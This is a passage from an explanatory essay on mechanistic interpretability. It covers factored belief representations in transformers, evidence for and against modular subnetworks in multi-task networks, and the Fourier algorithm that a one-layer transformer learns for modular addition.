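The factored encoding saves space by leaving out correlations. Suppose A and B are certain to be in the same-numbered state, with each number equally likely. The joint probabilities are $(\tfrac12, 0, 0, \tfrac12)$. If A and B are instead independent, with each state equally likely, the joint probabilities are $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. Both cases have $p = q = \tfrac12$, so their factored encodings are identical, even though the two cases can lead to different predictions.

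Nothing is lost, however, if the factors are conditionally independent. This means that, once the token is known, one can update each factor's vector without looking at the others. The matrix for the whole system is then a tensor product, $T^{(x)} = T_A^{(x)} \otimes T_B^{(x)}$, where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one object by every entry of the other, and

$$(\eta_A \otimes \eta_B)\,(T_A^{(x)} \otimes T_B^{(x)}) = (\eta_A T_A^{(x)}) \otimes (\eta_B T_B^{(x)}).$$

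If the joint probabilities start as products of the separate ones, they remain products after every token, so $p$ and $q$ are enough to reconstruct them all. The factors may still influence each other. For instance, A's latest output could determine B's transition rule, because the token reveals that output to the predictor.

Shai and colleagues propose that transformers are biased towards factored encodings, even when a joint encoding would fit into the network and predict better. They call this the factored world hypothesis.

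### Five processes behind 433 tokens

In the main experiment, three of the factors are Mess3 processes, which each emit one of three sub-tokens. The other two are Bloch Walks, which each emit one of four. No finite hidden Markov model can generate a Bloch Walk, but a predictive vector with three entries is enough to track it, and its belief geometry lies within a disc. Each combination of five sub-tokens has its own token, which gives $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ tokens, or 433 with a marker for the start of a sequence. For example, the combination (2, 0, 1, 3, 1) becomes token 200. The token numbers are arbitrary labels, so the input doesn't show which tokens share a sub-token.

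The standard model has four layers, three attention heads per layer and a width of 120, and trains on sequences of eight tokens. Each factor's predictive vector has three entries but varies in only two dimensions. With five factors, a joint encoding therefore varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions and a factored one in $5 \times 2 = 10$.

Shai and colleagues first fitted a linear regression from the residual stream after the last block to the true predictive vectors. It recovered the geometry of all five factors, and its error fell along with the training loss. But a joint encoding would pass this test as well as a separate one, because adding up joint probabilities gives the separate ones, as in $pq + p(1-q) = p$, and addition is linear.

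They therefore counted dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The table shows how many of these directions account for 95% of the variance.

| | Dimensions for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|
| Before training | about 100 |
| After training | 11 |
| Predicted for a factored encoding | 10 |
| Predicted for a joint encoding | 135 |

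The joint prediction is 135 rather than 242 because many of the directions in a joint encoding vary very little. But the standard model has only 120 dimensions and could not have reached 135, so its result doesn't show that training favors factoring. Models of width 480 provide better evidence, because they have room for all 242 dimensions and still learned the factored form. Training on sequences of 33 or 101 tokens made no meaningful difference.

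### Varying one factor at a time

To test whether each factor has its own directions, which a low dimension count doesn't show, Shai and colleagues fixed the sub-token sequences of four factors, varied the fifth and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the mean activation, which removes the contribution of the four fixed factors. They repeated this for many choices of the fixed sequences, pooled the results and used PCA to find the fifth factor's directions.

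At the 95% threshold, the dimensions of the five factors added up to 14, while the data for all the factors together took up 12. The excess over the predicted 10 came from the Bloch Walks, which each needed four dimensions instead of two. In an untrained network, each factor took up about as many dimensions as all five together.

The paper treats a match between the sum and the union as a sign that the subspaces are perpendicular, but this isn't quite right. Two lines that cross at 45 degrees span a plane, so their dimensions add up perfectly without the lines being perpendicular. The paper's other measure tests the angles directly. For two subspaces of $k$ dimensions, it is

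$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2 \theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between them, a generalisation of the angle between two lines. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. For the two leading directions of each factor, it fell markedly during training in all ten pairs of factors. It did not fall in this way when the researchers included further directions. The two leading directions were enough to recover most of a factor's geometry, so each factor has a plane of its own that is nearly perpendicular to the others, along with some weaker variation that the factors share.

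*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives a heuristic argument for why near-perpendicular subspaces form in a different setting, and leaves a proof to future work. If later layers use a subspace to make one kind of prediction, anything else stored there corrupts that prediction, so training pushes the other information out.

The separation begins in the embeddings, before any attention or MLP layer. After training, the token vectors varied in only about 12 dimensions. Three sub-tokens span a triangle, which has two dimensions, and four span a tetrahedron, which has three, so the five factors need $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 = 12$. A token's vector is therefore roughly a sum of one vector for each of its sub-tokens:

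$$e(x) \approx v_1(z_1) + v_2(z_2) + \dots + v_5(z_5).$$

Seventeen such vectors are enough to build all 432 tokens. This structure is absent at the start of training, so the network must have learned it from the statistics of the sequences. Transferring only the attention layers or only the MLPs would discard it.

Each block adds to the residual stream, so the embedding of the current token can persist to the last layer. The 12 dimensions that the factors occupy there may therefore include traces of the sub-tokens as well as the predictive vectors.

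### Noise that links the factors

In the cases so far, a factored encoding has been as accurate as a joint one. Shai and colleagues made it less accurate by passing the tokens through a noisy channel that had probability $\varepsilon$ of replacing each token with a random one. The input doesn't show which tokens were replaced, and this uncertainty makes the factors statistically dependent.

Suppose a token is equally likely to be genuine or noise. If it is genuine, it raises the probability of state 1 to 0.9 for both A and B, and if it is noise, it leaves both at 0.5. The probability that both processes are in state 1 is then $(0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53$. Each process is in state 1 with probability 0.7, so a factored encoding would give $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, which is too low because a genuine token is evidence about both processes at once.

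At every noise level up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then expanded later as the network reduced its loss further. Models trained with up to 5% noise differed only slightly from the noise-free one. From 10% upwards, they used more and more dimensions, but even at 50% their variance was spread more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

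Shai and colleagues conclude that factoring is an inductive bias of the architecture, since models adopt it even when it makes their predictions worse. The models clearly go through an early factored phase, but it may have a more general cause. Training tends to pick up the strongest regularities first, and in these data most of what can be predicted comes from the separate factors, while the correlations created by noise add less. In the noise-free run, the activations even passed through a stage with fewer than 10 dimensions, as one would expect if the network adds dimensions roughly in order of usefulness.

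The output step of a transformer also suits separate factors. The network sums contributions to each token's score and then exponentiates the sum, so contributions from different subspaces multiply, as the probabilities of independent events do.

A stricter test would use data in which the correlation between two factors is as useful as either factor alone, for example because the tokens depend partly on whether two hidden bits match. If models still began by encoding the bits separately, they would have a bias towards factoring itself, not just towards whatever reduces the loss fastest.

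Recurrent networks also factor, though less cleanly, so attention isn't necessary for factoring. A plain recurrent network of width 32 needed 10 dimensions to capture about 95% of the variance, but one of width 64 needed about 16. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with a gated memory, spread their activations over more dimensions even at width 32. A plain recurrent network of width 256 could hold the full joint encoding, but it still came closer to the factored prediction. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) had earlier found essentially the same belief geometries in transformers and several kinds of recurrent network. Factoring may result from the training objective, which these networks share with transformers.

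### Do the directions affect the output?

Shai and colleagues measured what one can read from the activations. They don't report, in the paper or its appendices, an experiment in which they change a factor's plane and check the effect on the output. Because the separation starts in the embeddings, they suggest that later layers use the factored subspaces, but this evidence is indirect.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran a causal test on the 2024 study's Mess3 transformer, which tracks a single process. They used several methods to find a plane that encodes the beliefs, moved the activations within that plane to a new belief, and compared the output with the correct prediction for that belief. The table shows the mean squared errors.

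| How they found the plane | Error in reading beliefs | Error in the output after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Training on the interventions themselves | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression found the plane from which beliefs are easiest to read, but changing the activations there had almost no effect on the output. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. For a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $c$ with the belief, measured on $n$ examples, the weight is

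$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}.$$

Without the ridge penalty, regression can use a tiny covariance to give a huge weight to a direction that barely varies. In this model, one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ had 91.5% of the total squared weight. The plane found by training on interventions was almost perpendicular to the ordinary regression plane, at 89.8 degrees, but only 28.9 degrees from the ridge plane. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by its effect on the output, so the good steering results partly reflect that choice. The results still show that the transformer uses a belief plane that regression can find.

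Varying one factor at a time largely avoids this problem, because PCA selects directions with high variance. But this works only when researchers can hold the other factors fixed. For factors that depend on each other, Shai and colleagues propose finding the subspaces by regression. They discard the weakest directions, choosing the cutoff by how well the regression predicts new data. Emneby and colleagues found that this check can fail, because their ordinary regression also predicted held-out beliefs better than the ridge version did.

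A linear probe can sometimes recover beliefs even from an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on four-state processes and found that the probe recovered the beliefs about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones. The result seems to depend on the process, because in Ray and colleagues' experiment with a mixture of two Mess3 processes, the regression explained 98.5% of the variance in a trained transformer and about 45% in an untrained one. In X's processes, the last four tokens alone predicted the beliefs about as well as the activations did, or better, and even random layers pass on information about recent tokens.

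X also replaced activations with ones from other sequences and measured the change in the output by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. When the tokens gave clear evidence about the hidden state, an activation from the same inferred state changed the output by 0.009, and one from a different state changed it by 0.236. When the tokens gave little evidence, the two figures were 0.001 and 0.003. The activations' effect on the output therefore depends on the state, but this dependence almost disappears when the states are hard to tell apart.

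None of these experiments changes one factor while others are present. In the five-factor model, researchers could move the activations within one factor's plane and compare the output with the exact probabilities, which they can calculate because they know the processes. If the plane is a module, the predictions for that factor's sub-tokens should change by the calculated amount, and the predictions for the other four factors should stay the same.

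### Replications and larger models

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a similar transformer on the same kinds of factors and the same number of sub-token combinations, but with different parameters. Simplex, where several of the factored paper's authors work, supported the project, so it isn't a fully independent replication. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and grouped these directions without using the true beliefs. Five of the groups matched the five factors and explained 31% to 89% of the variance in the beliefs about them (mean 61%).

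Levinson also reports "cross-component entanglement", in which the PCA projection that best showed each factor also separated the tokens of at least one other factor. This need not contradict the finding of perpendicular planes, because PCA chooses directions only by how much the activations vary. If two factors vary about equally, PCA can mix them in one direction even when their planes are perpendicular. Two of the projections also shared two of their three directions, so they were bound to show some of the same structure. Varying one factor at a time in Levinson's model would show whether its planes overlap.

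Models trained on ordinary text seem to separate such quantities less neatly. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, gave ten language models documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and changed topic every four. They looked for the planes that encode the number of sentences since the last language switch and since the last topic change. They then removed one plane at a time and trained a new decoder on what was left.

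| Plane removed | Loss of language information | Loss of topic information |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 84% | 2.8% |
| Topic | 1.6% | 57% |

This is a double dissociation in what a decoder can recover, but the planes were far from perpendicular: the smaller angle between them averaged 54 degrees, compared with about 80 degrees for unrelated planes. Retraining the decoder makes the test lenient. A direction at 54 degrees to the removed plane keeps about 81% of its length, and a new decoder can use what remains. A layer inside the network, which was trained on the original activations, might not work as well on the altered ones.

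Zhang and Marin-Llobet also shifted activations within the planes. A full shift gave the intended decoded value in 94% of cases. But they tested only one shift on the models' output, in the language plane, and it did not consistently affect the expected language more than an equally large shift in the topic plane did. They changed one layer at one position, so the models may have recovered the original information from elsewhere. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that these planes control the output separately.

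In image models, directions for different properties also tend to be closer to perpendicular after training. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports an average similarity of about 0.1 between directions for different properties in pretrained models, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialised one.

Extending the factored world hypothesis to language models is harder than these parallels suggest. A large model could not store a joint encoding of even 20 three-state processes, so it has to compress in some way, and separate subspaces in it would be little evidence of a preference for factoring. Natural text also has no definitive list of factors, and topics, speakers and grammar influence each other in ways that a token may not reveal. In the synthetic data, each factor's predictive vector corresponds exactly to its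 next sub-token probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the model encodes hidden states or the next output. Ray and colleagues' mixture does separate the two, because its beliefs vary in five dimensions and its next-token probabilities in only two. The trained transformer encoded all five. Ray and colleagues add that such geometry appears most cleanly when the initial weights are small, so the training set-up may matter as well as the architecture.

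Even in the five-factor model, the planes may well share attention heads, since the standard version has only three heads per layer. If a layer's attention updates all five factors, at least one head must update more than one of them, and a head of width 40 has enough dimensions for several two-dimensional planes. To find out which weights maintain which plane, researchers would have to switch off heads and MLP neurons one at a time and measure how much worse the predictions for each factor become.

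## Several tasks in one network: whether separate parts form

To predict a single token, the network had to track all five hidden processes, which ran in parallel. A network that learns several distinct tasks could give each task its own weights, share one set across all of them, or mix the two. Csordás and colleagues, whose networks failed the reuse test by learning addition twice, also tested specialisation, the use of different weights for different functions.

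### Addition and multiplication

The networks had to add or multiply two two-digit numbers modulo 100. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified which operation to perform. Csordás and colleagues learned one mask on addition examples and another on multiplication examples. If $M_+$ and $M_\times$ are the sets of weights that the two masks keep, their overlap is

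$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M_+ \cap M_\times|}{|M_+ \cup M_\times|}, \qquad \mathrm{IoMin} = \frac{|M_+ \cap M_\times|}{\min(|M_+|, |M_\times|)}.$$

Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if it used all the addition weights, the IoU would be only $1/3.8 = 0.26$, while the IoMin would be 1. A low IoU can therefore reflect a difference in size, so the researchers relied mainly on how accuracy changed when they applied a mask.

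In both a feedforward network and an LSTM, addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. With only its addition weights left, the feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were less separate.

A network that learned addition and multiplication through the same inputs and outputs shared more weights between the two tasks than one that learned the same addition twice through separate inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where data enter and leave a network than on what the network computes. Sharing also depends on spare capacity. They trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, so learning a new first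 layer for each task would have been enough. The network mostly used new weights for each task, and reused old ones only when few free weights remained.

They also tested a transformer on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a model must translate into actions. After the transformer had trained on all kinds of command, they learned a mask on data that left out certain combinations. The masked model did much worse on those combinations. They infer that the weights the mask removed served particular combinations rather than general rules. But a mask depends on the data used to learn it, as Ahuja and colleagues found with questions, so the transformer may have contained a general rule that the mask removed.

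### Choosing a function and applying it

A transformer can also reuse its weights by writing out an intermediate result and reading it back. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained transformers to apply five functions in a row to six symbols. Each function replaced every symbol according to a fixed one-to-one table, and five task tokens at the start of the prompt specified the functions. Each of the five positions had its own four functions plus the identity, which changes nothing, giving $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible compositions.

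In the step-by-step format, the model wrote out all six symbols after each function. Training on about 100 compositions was enough for it to perform nearly all 3,125. In the direct format, the model wrote only the final result, and it failed on new compositions even after training on 2,000.

The step-by-step model makes a fresh pass through its layers for each symbol it writes, so the same weights can apply whichever function comes next. A direct model must do all five steps in one pass. If it applies $F$ in an early layer and $G$ in a later one, it can compute $F$ then $G$, but it needs a second copy of one of them to compute $G$ then $F$. This argument doesn't fully explain the direct model's failure, because each function in the experiment had a fixed place in the order. Ramesh and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer per step could solve the task in the direct format. They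 suggest that training instead led the model to memorise the compositions it had seen.

Even in the step-by-step format, models trained only on functions in their usual places could not apply them in other places. Adding 100 reordered compositions to the training data helped only partly.

To find out which layers compute the answer, Ramesh and colleagues applied the final unembedding after every attention and MLP layer and checked whether it already gave the right symbol. Accuracy often rose sharply after MLP layers but rarely after attention layers. In a one-layer model, attention went mainly to two tokens, the one naming the current function and the symbol that function applied to. They concluded that attention selects the function and the MLP executes it, though in the anonymous review copy of *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* they wrote only that the attention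 layers "seem to select" it.

The cautious wording fits the evidence better because the evidence comes from observing a working network without switching off any part of it. In a one-layer model, the architecture also leaves little alternative. Attention adds vectors together, but the result of applying function 3 to symbol 7 depends on the combination of the two, and the MLP is the part suited to computing combinations. In the 12-layer model, the unembedding detects only results already in their final form, so it could miss work that attention layers do earlier. A causal test would replace what one attention layer reads from a task token with what it reads when the token names another function. If that layer selects the function, the model should then apply that other function.

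### A penalty on the weights

In the scrambled-digit experiment, networks shared weights between tasks when no free ones were left. Shi and colleagues instead limited the available weights by penalizing them during training, and found that strong penalties made the tasks more separate. They trained a feedforward network with three hidden layers on five rules at once: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and the composite $a(a+b)$. The inputs $a$ and $b$ were seven-bit numbers, and each rule had its own seven output units.

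The penalty adds to the loss $l$ times the average of $|w|^\gamma$ in each weight matrix. With $\gamma = 1$, it pushes a weight toward zero equally hard no matter how small the weight is, which drives unneeded weights to zero. With $\gamma = 2$, the push weakens as the weight shrinks, so many small weights remain.

To find the weights that matter for a rule, the researchers removed one weight $q$ at a time and measured the change in that rule's output $f_r$:

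$$S_{r,q} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| f_r(x) - f_r^{(-q)}(x) \big\|^2.$$

For each rule, they kept the top quarter of the weights in every matrix, leaving out any that had practically no effect. They call the resulting subnetwork a functional token, a term unrelated to the tokens of a sequence. Networks reduced to one rule's weights kept much of their accuracy on that rule and lost accuracy on the others.

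The drop in performance on the other rules is weak evidence of separate parts, because the method guarantees it. A weight that feeds directly into the output units for $a+b$ can't affect the output for $ab$, so it scores zero for $ab$ and is left out of that subnetwork. The $ab$ subnetwork therefore has no connections to the $a+b$ outputs, regardless of what the hidden layers do.

Better evidence comes from a score $M$ for each hidden layer. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule $r$, the weight's own score is

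$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - 1/5}{1 - 1/5}.$$

The score $z$ is 1 for a weight that serves one rule, 0.375 for one that serves two rules equally, and 0 for one that serves all five equally. $M$ is the average of $z$, with important weights counting for more. Without a penalty, the median $M$ after training was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the three layers. With $l = 5$, it reached 0.883 in the third layer, while the first layer remained only weakly specialised. The $\gamma = 2$ penalty gave larger subnetworks and lower scores in the deeper layers.

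These scores need a baseline. Suppose each rule's mask kept a random fraction $f$ of a layer's weights, independently of the other masks, and all the weights it kept were equally important. Then $M$ would be

$$M_0 = \frac{1 - (1-f)^5 - f}{4f},$$

which is 0.51 when $f$ is a quarter. Networks without a penalty thus share more weights between rules than unrelated masks would. But $M_0$ rises to 0.88 when $f$ is 5%, and a strong penalty does shrink the masks, so some of the increase in $M$ may come from their size alone. The calculation is rough, since a penalised network has few non-zero weights to select from. Random masks of matching size, drawn only from the surviving weights, would give a fairer comparison.

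The increase with depth also fits what Csordás and colleagues found about inputs and outputs.

| Tasks | Inputs | Outputs | Where the tasks share weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition or multiplication (Csordás and colleagues) | Common | Common | Mostly in the input and output layers |
| Two additions (Csordás and colleagues) | Separate | Separate | Hardly anywhere |
| Five rules (Shi and colleagues) | Common | Separate | Mostly in the early layers |

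In all three cases, tasks share weights near the inputs or outputs they have in common and use different weights near those they don't. Training the five-rule network with the same outputs for every rule, and an input indicating which rule to apply, would show whether the penalty still separates the tasks in the last hidden layer.

Changing one rule's weight in the training loss often affected the others. Giving $ab$ or $a(a+b)$ five times the usual weight raised average accuracy on all five rules. Doing the same for either square improved accuracy on that square but lowered average accuracy on the other rules. Increasing the weight of $a+b$ lowered accuracy on both $a+b$ and the other rules. The rules evidently interact during training, even when the final network looks specialised.

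To test recomposition, Shi and colleagues passed the output of the addition subnetwork, together with $a$, to the multiplication subnetwork. At $l = 5$ and $l = 10$, this matched or beat the full network's accuracy on $a(a+b)$. But the researchers connected the two subnetworks themselves, and one could also run the full network twice in the same way, first to get $a+b$ and then to get the product. The test shows that the extracted subnetworks still work on such inputs, but not whether the full network uses its addition weights when it computes $a(a+b)$ in a single pass.

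The transformer control is much narrower than the feedforward experiments. Its two blocks have a width of 32 and receive two tokens, one for each number, so attention has almost nothing to select. Shi and colleagues analysed 23 runs, leaving out seven that used a different batch size. They used one task family, one penalty strength and an approximate importance score based on gradients. As in the feedforward experiments, subnetworks for single rules kept their own function and did worse on the others, but separate output units guarantee the worse performance. The control shows that the extraction method can preserve a rule in a small transformer, but it doesn't test whether sparsity makes transformers modular or whether their deeper layers specialise as those of the feedforward networks do.

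### Several recurrences in one transformer

More direct evidence about transformers comes from *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, which covers decoder-only models trained on sequences of the form

$$q_t = a_1 q_{t-1} + a_2 q_{t-2} \pmod{127}.$$

The coefficients $(a_1, a_2)$ define the rule. In one setting, a tag before each value identified the rule that produced it, and the rule could change at every step. In the other, each sequence followed a single rule, which the model had to infer from the values. A two-layer model of width 1,024 learned ten rules with tags but only two without them.

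How the rules were introduced also limited how many a model could learn. Models trained on all the untagged rules together learned only three or four, even with more layers or greater width. When the researchers added the rules one at a time, two-layer models learned five and four-layer models learned ten.

Data for one rule could help or hinder the learning of another. A model learned the second of two rules from 30% of that rule's possible examples, but failed to learn it when the researchers added 5% of the examples for the first rule. The model could not learn the first rule from 30% of its examples alone, but could when it also saw half the examples for the second. If two fully separate parts had each learned one rule, the data for one rule would not have affected the learning of the other. The two rules therefore were not learned independently, although the finished network might still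 separate them.

To see where the network distinguishes two untagged rules, the researchers trained linear probes to identify the rule from activations. The probes did no better than chance in the first layer but were right 98 to 99% of the time in the second layer's MLP. This would fit a shared first stage followed by rule-specific processing, but one-layer transformers also learned both rules, and linear probes could not detect the rule in them either. Evidently, a network can apply the right rule without representing which rule it is using in a form that a linear probe can read.

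The paper also explicitly constructs a two-layer transformer for the untagged task. Its first layer checks every candidate rule at each position, and its second layer combines the latest checks. A probe should easily recover the rule from the first layer's checks, so the trained networks seem to work differently from this construction.

Another test used sequences with tags but random values. A model that applies the named rule to the last two values should still predict the rule's output, even though the earlier values fit no rule. Four models trained on complete sequences did so every time. Four others were trained with 10% of the values hidden, which encourages a model to learn alternative formulas based on earlier values. All four still applied the rule $(2, 3)$ perfectly. On the rule $(1, 1)$, two were perfect, but the other two matched the rule's output only 29% and 59% of the time.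 One network can therefore handle two similar rules in different ways, and the same training procedure can produce different mechanisms.

Attention maps would not have revealed this, because even models that used only the last two values gave some attention to earlier ones. This is a reason to treat the attention maps of Ramesh and colleagues as a guide to what to test, not as proof of how the model works.

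### Chance between runs

Differences between runs may arise because transformers often learn an attention pattern suddenly, at a time that varies with the random seed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten runs did at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average.

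The researchers then compared the first checkpoint that solved a task with the one just before it. They ran the earlier model on the same prompt but replaced the attention patterns of some heads with those from the later model. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already use the right information but did not yet attend to it, and the missing ability to attend to it was spread over several heads.

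Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues turned to two procedural tasks. In the linear-map task, the model reads 16 random bits and must output 16 new ones. Each new bit is the parity of three input bits, that is, 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A fixed matrix $A$ determines which three:

$$x' = Ax \pmod 2.$$

Each row of $A$ is a separate small task. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and finding two of the right three doesn't improve the prediction, because the third can always flip the parity. This helps explain why the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped abruptly. Each drop came from learning one row, and in the example the researchers examined, two heads learned the row together. The order and timing in which the rows were learned varied across seeds.

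The model had 16 rows to learn but only 8 heads, so some heads must have served more than one row. A head can do this by attending to different bits at different output positions. A head in such a network therefore need not serve only one task, and which heads serve which tasks may differ from run to run.

In the cellular-automaton task, each new cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, and the model had to infer from earlier rows which of 256 rules applied. Wider rows made the right cells harder to find. With rows of 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers added a bias that steered attention towards the right cells, models began to improve after about 100 steps, whatever the width. A similar bias let models learn the linear-map task almost immediately. In both tasks, learning where to attend was harder than learning the computation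 that followed.

If chance decides when a network learns each pattern, a single trained network is weak evidence of how transformers divide tasks between heads, and a network whose training stops early may lack a part that would have formed later. However, both procedural tasks use patterns tied to fixed positions, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that patterns that depend on content, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently.

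### Language models and untrained networks

Language models trained on text also show signs of specialisation, though some of it may exist before training. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, identified the 0.1% of MLP neurons most important to each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, against 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks outside it. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, applied a similar method to a 410-million-parameter model from its first training step. Before any training, two grammar tasks already shared 15.3% of their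 most important neurons, about 3.6 times the baseline for related tasks. This overlap rose to more than 50% during training, mostly in two sudden jumps. Li and Li conclude that inputs and architecture largely shape the partition before learning begins. Their evidence is too narrow for that conclusion, because the two tasks are nearly identical. Both test whether words like "this" or "these" agree with a noun, one using regular nouns and the other irregular nouns. Physical reasoning tasks overlapped hardly more with each other than with tasks from other domains.

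An untrained network can show such overlap because similar prompts produce similar activity even when the weights are random. Any measure of importance based on that activity will then select many of the same neurons. Han and colleagues compared their models with GPT-2, a much weaker model in which the three kinds of reasoning did not separate. But GPT-2 is also trained, so the comparison can't show how much structure comes from the prompts and the architecture alone. Claims that training created separate parts therefore need an untrained copy of the same network as a control.

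In the procedural experiments, researchers could also apply the same measurements to several untrained networks and count only the difference as an effect of training. Shi and colleagues tracked $M$ from 1,000 to 5,000 epochs, so their curves don't show how specialised the weights appear at the start of training. Ramesh and colleagues found that task tokens and data tokens lie in perpendicular directions, but random vectors in a wide network are nearly perpendicular anyway.

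For tests that remove part of a network, researchers could compare the joint network with networks trained on one task each, all starting from the joint network's initial weights. An untrained network can't serve as the comparison in these tests because it has no skill to lose. If each task relies on mostly the same weights when learned alone as it does in the joint network, then learning the tasks together contributed little to their separation.

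## Arithmetic: an algorithm recovered from the weights

In modular addition, the numbers run from 0 to $p-1$ and then start again at 0, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 = 1. The name is unrelated to modules in a network. Removing or copying parts of a network shows which parts a task depends on, but seldom what they compute. For modular addition, researchers have written the network's computation as a formula and checked it against the weights.

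In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out from the weights how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The model has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and a width of 128. It reads three tokens, $a$, $b$ and "=", and gives its answer at the last one. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but failed on the other pairs until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

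### Adding by rotation

The embedding places every number $x$ on a circle, at the angle $wx$ with $w = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, and the network uses several at once. For each frequency, the embedding supplies the cosine and sine of $wa$ and $wb$. The attention and MLP layers then combine them into

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

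The output weights use these two numbers to give each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

When $p$ is prime, this score equals 1 only for the correct answer. The network adds the scores from all its frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

For $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, consecutive numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. If $a = 3$ and $b = 6$, then $a$ lies at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and $b$ lies at 308.6 degrees, with cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The angle-addition formulas give −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and 0.97 for its sine. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, the position of 2, which is the correct answer because 3 + 6 = 9 is 2 modulo 7. The table shows the scores of all seven candidates.

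| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $k = 3$ | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer's lead over the wrong ones shrinks as $p$ grows. At $p = 113$, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the closest wrong answer scores about 2.6.

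### Removing frequencies

In the attention layer, two of the four heads compute products of sines and cosines at one frequency, and the other two mainly amplify the embeddings. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 follow a single frequency closely. The output weights use only ten directions of MLP activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and the neurons of one frequency feed only that frequency's two directions. The MLP therefore contains five groups of neurons that perform the same computation in parallel, each at its own frequency. These groups are modules in both wiring and function, though they share the attention layer and the embeddings.

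To test this reading, Nanda and colleagues wrote the output scores for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves, then deleted some of the waves. Deleting any of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other did not raise it. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the other waves had been making the output slightly worse.

Deleting waves from the output shows only what the output is made of, so the tests inside the network matter more. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by just 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

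Because they knew the frequencies, the researchers could also follow the algorithm through training. It formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped. The network contained a general method well before it could answer new pairs accurately, which is similar to what Ahuja and colleagues found when they extracted grammar rules by pruning.

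### The clock and the pizza

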